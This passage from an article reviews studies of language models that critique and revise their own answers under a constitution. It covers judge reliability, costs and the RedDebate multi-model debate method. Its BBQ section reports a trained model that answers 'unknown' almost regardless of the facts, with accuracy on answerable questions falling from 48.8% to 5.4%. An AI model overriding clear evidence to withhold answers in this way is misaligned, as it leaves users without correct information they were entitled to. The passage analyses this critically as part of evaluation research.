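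People still preferred the trained model to prompted Reflect, giving it 69.9% of their individual votes, but the judge gave it 83.7% on the same items. The direction of the result is probably right, but the judge's figure seems too high.

This problem would be worse when comparing critiqued and direct revisions of the same draft, which might differ even less. Researchers would need many more human ratings to detect a gain of a few points from the critique.

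The judge was unreliable in the law tests. It gave the trained Qwen model a win rate over system prompting of only 15.8% with a constitution of 12 legal principles, but 48.7% with the full set of 53. In a separate sample of legal answers, people preferred the trained model more often than the judge did. The researchers left law out of their main results because they didn't trust the judge there.

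### A principle can override the evidence

Another test, BBQ, has an answer key, which makes over-correction easier to see. Its questions are about people from different social groups. Some give too little information to identify a person, so the right answer is "unknown", while others supply the missing facts. The researchers gave the models a constitution with instructions to avoid stereotypes, rely on the context and answer "unknown" when the context doesn't settle the question.

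After training, the model's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 97.0% on questions with missing information but fell from 48.8% to 5.4% on questions that supplied the answer. The trained model answered "unknown" almost regardless of the facts. It could still answer most of the questions that supplied the answer when the prompt had no constitution, scoring 80.0%.

The paper's main text reports the small reduction in bias, but the loss of accuracy appears only in an appendix. The untrained model was already much less accurate when given the constitution, so the principles themselves caused some of the loss. The trained procedure lowered accuracy much further, possibly because it had the model look for ways to follow the principles more closely when the draft was already correct. We can't tell whether the critique was responsible, because there was no version that revised the draft without one.

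### Cheaper in total, but with more text to write

The trained models avoid the repeated prompts that Reflect needs, so they read much less text. They also write more.

| Procedure | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 724 | 238 | 961 |
| Prompted Reflect | 2,682 | 805 | 3,487 |
| Trained model | 724 | 1,424 | 2,148 |

The trained models use 38% fewer tokens in total than prompted Reflect, but they write more tokens, and written tokens usually cost more than read ones. At these averages, the trained models are more expensive if a written token costs more than about 3.2 times as much as a read one. Both methods cost at least twice as much as the system prompt alone.

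The critique itself accounts for only part of this. In prompted Reflect, critiques averaged 302 tokens and revisions 376. Revising directly could cut about 300 tokens per revision, nearly half the text written at this stage, but the model would still have to read the constitution and the draft and write a new answer. That reduction would be worthwhile if the critique rarely changes the result.

### Rules and critiques added together

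Some experiments add a principle and a critique at the same time. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a single model reflecting on its own answer and criticising that answer under a constitution. Comparing unguided self-revision with constitution-guided self-critique doesn't isolate the effect of the critique, because the second procedure also gives the model principles to check against.

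In a hypothetical example, unguided revision leaves 30% of answers unsafe. Giving the reviser the constitution lowers this to 22%, and adding a critique lowers it to 20%. Comparing only the first and last figures shows a 10-point improvement, although the critique contributed only 2 points. Isolating the critique's effect requires also testing revision with the constitution but no critique.

Asad and colleagues favour debate between models instead, because a model may not recognise its own mistakes. Several models answer the same provocative prompt, read one another's answers and respond again over several rounds. A separate evaluator then labels every answer as safe or unsafe. The team reports that debate reduced unsafe responses by up to 17.7% on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help. The criticism comes from other models, so the reduction isn't a gain from self-critique.

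Their error rate also counts answers from every round, including those written before any debate. If 40% of first answers and 10% of the answers in each of two later rounds were unsafe, the error rate would be 20%, twice the rate among the final answers.

RedDebate also has a memory. When a debate produces an unsafe answer, the system stores an explanation of what went wrong. In one version, it adds the most relevant explanations to later prompts, so criticism of one answer guides later ones. RedDebate reports that debate with memory reduced unsafe responses by over 23.5%. The constrained-writing experiment made a similar change by hand, moving the instructions from the feedback prompt to the first prompt. If critiques keep finding the same fault, they may be most useful as a new line in the system prompt, where the model reads it before writing and the developer doesn't have to pay for another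 critique each time.
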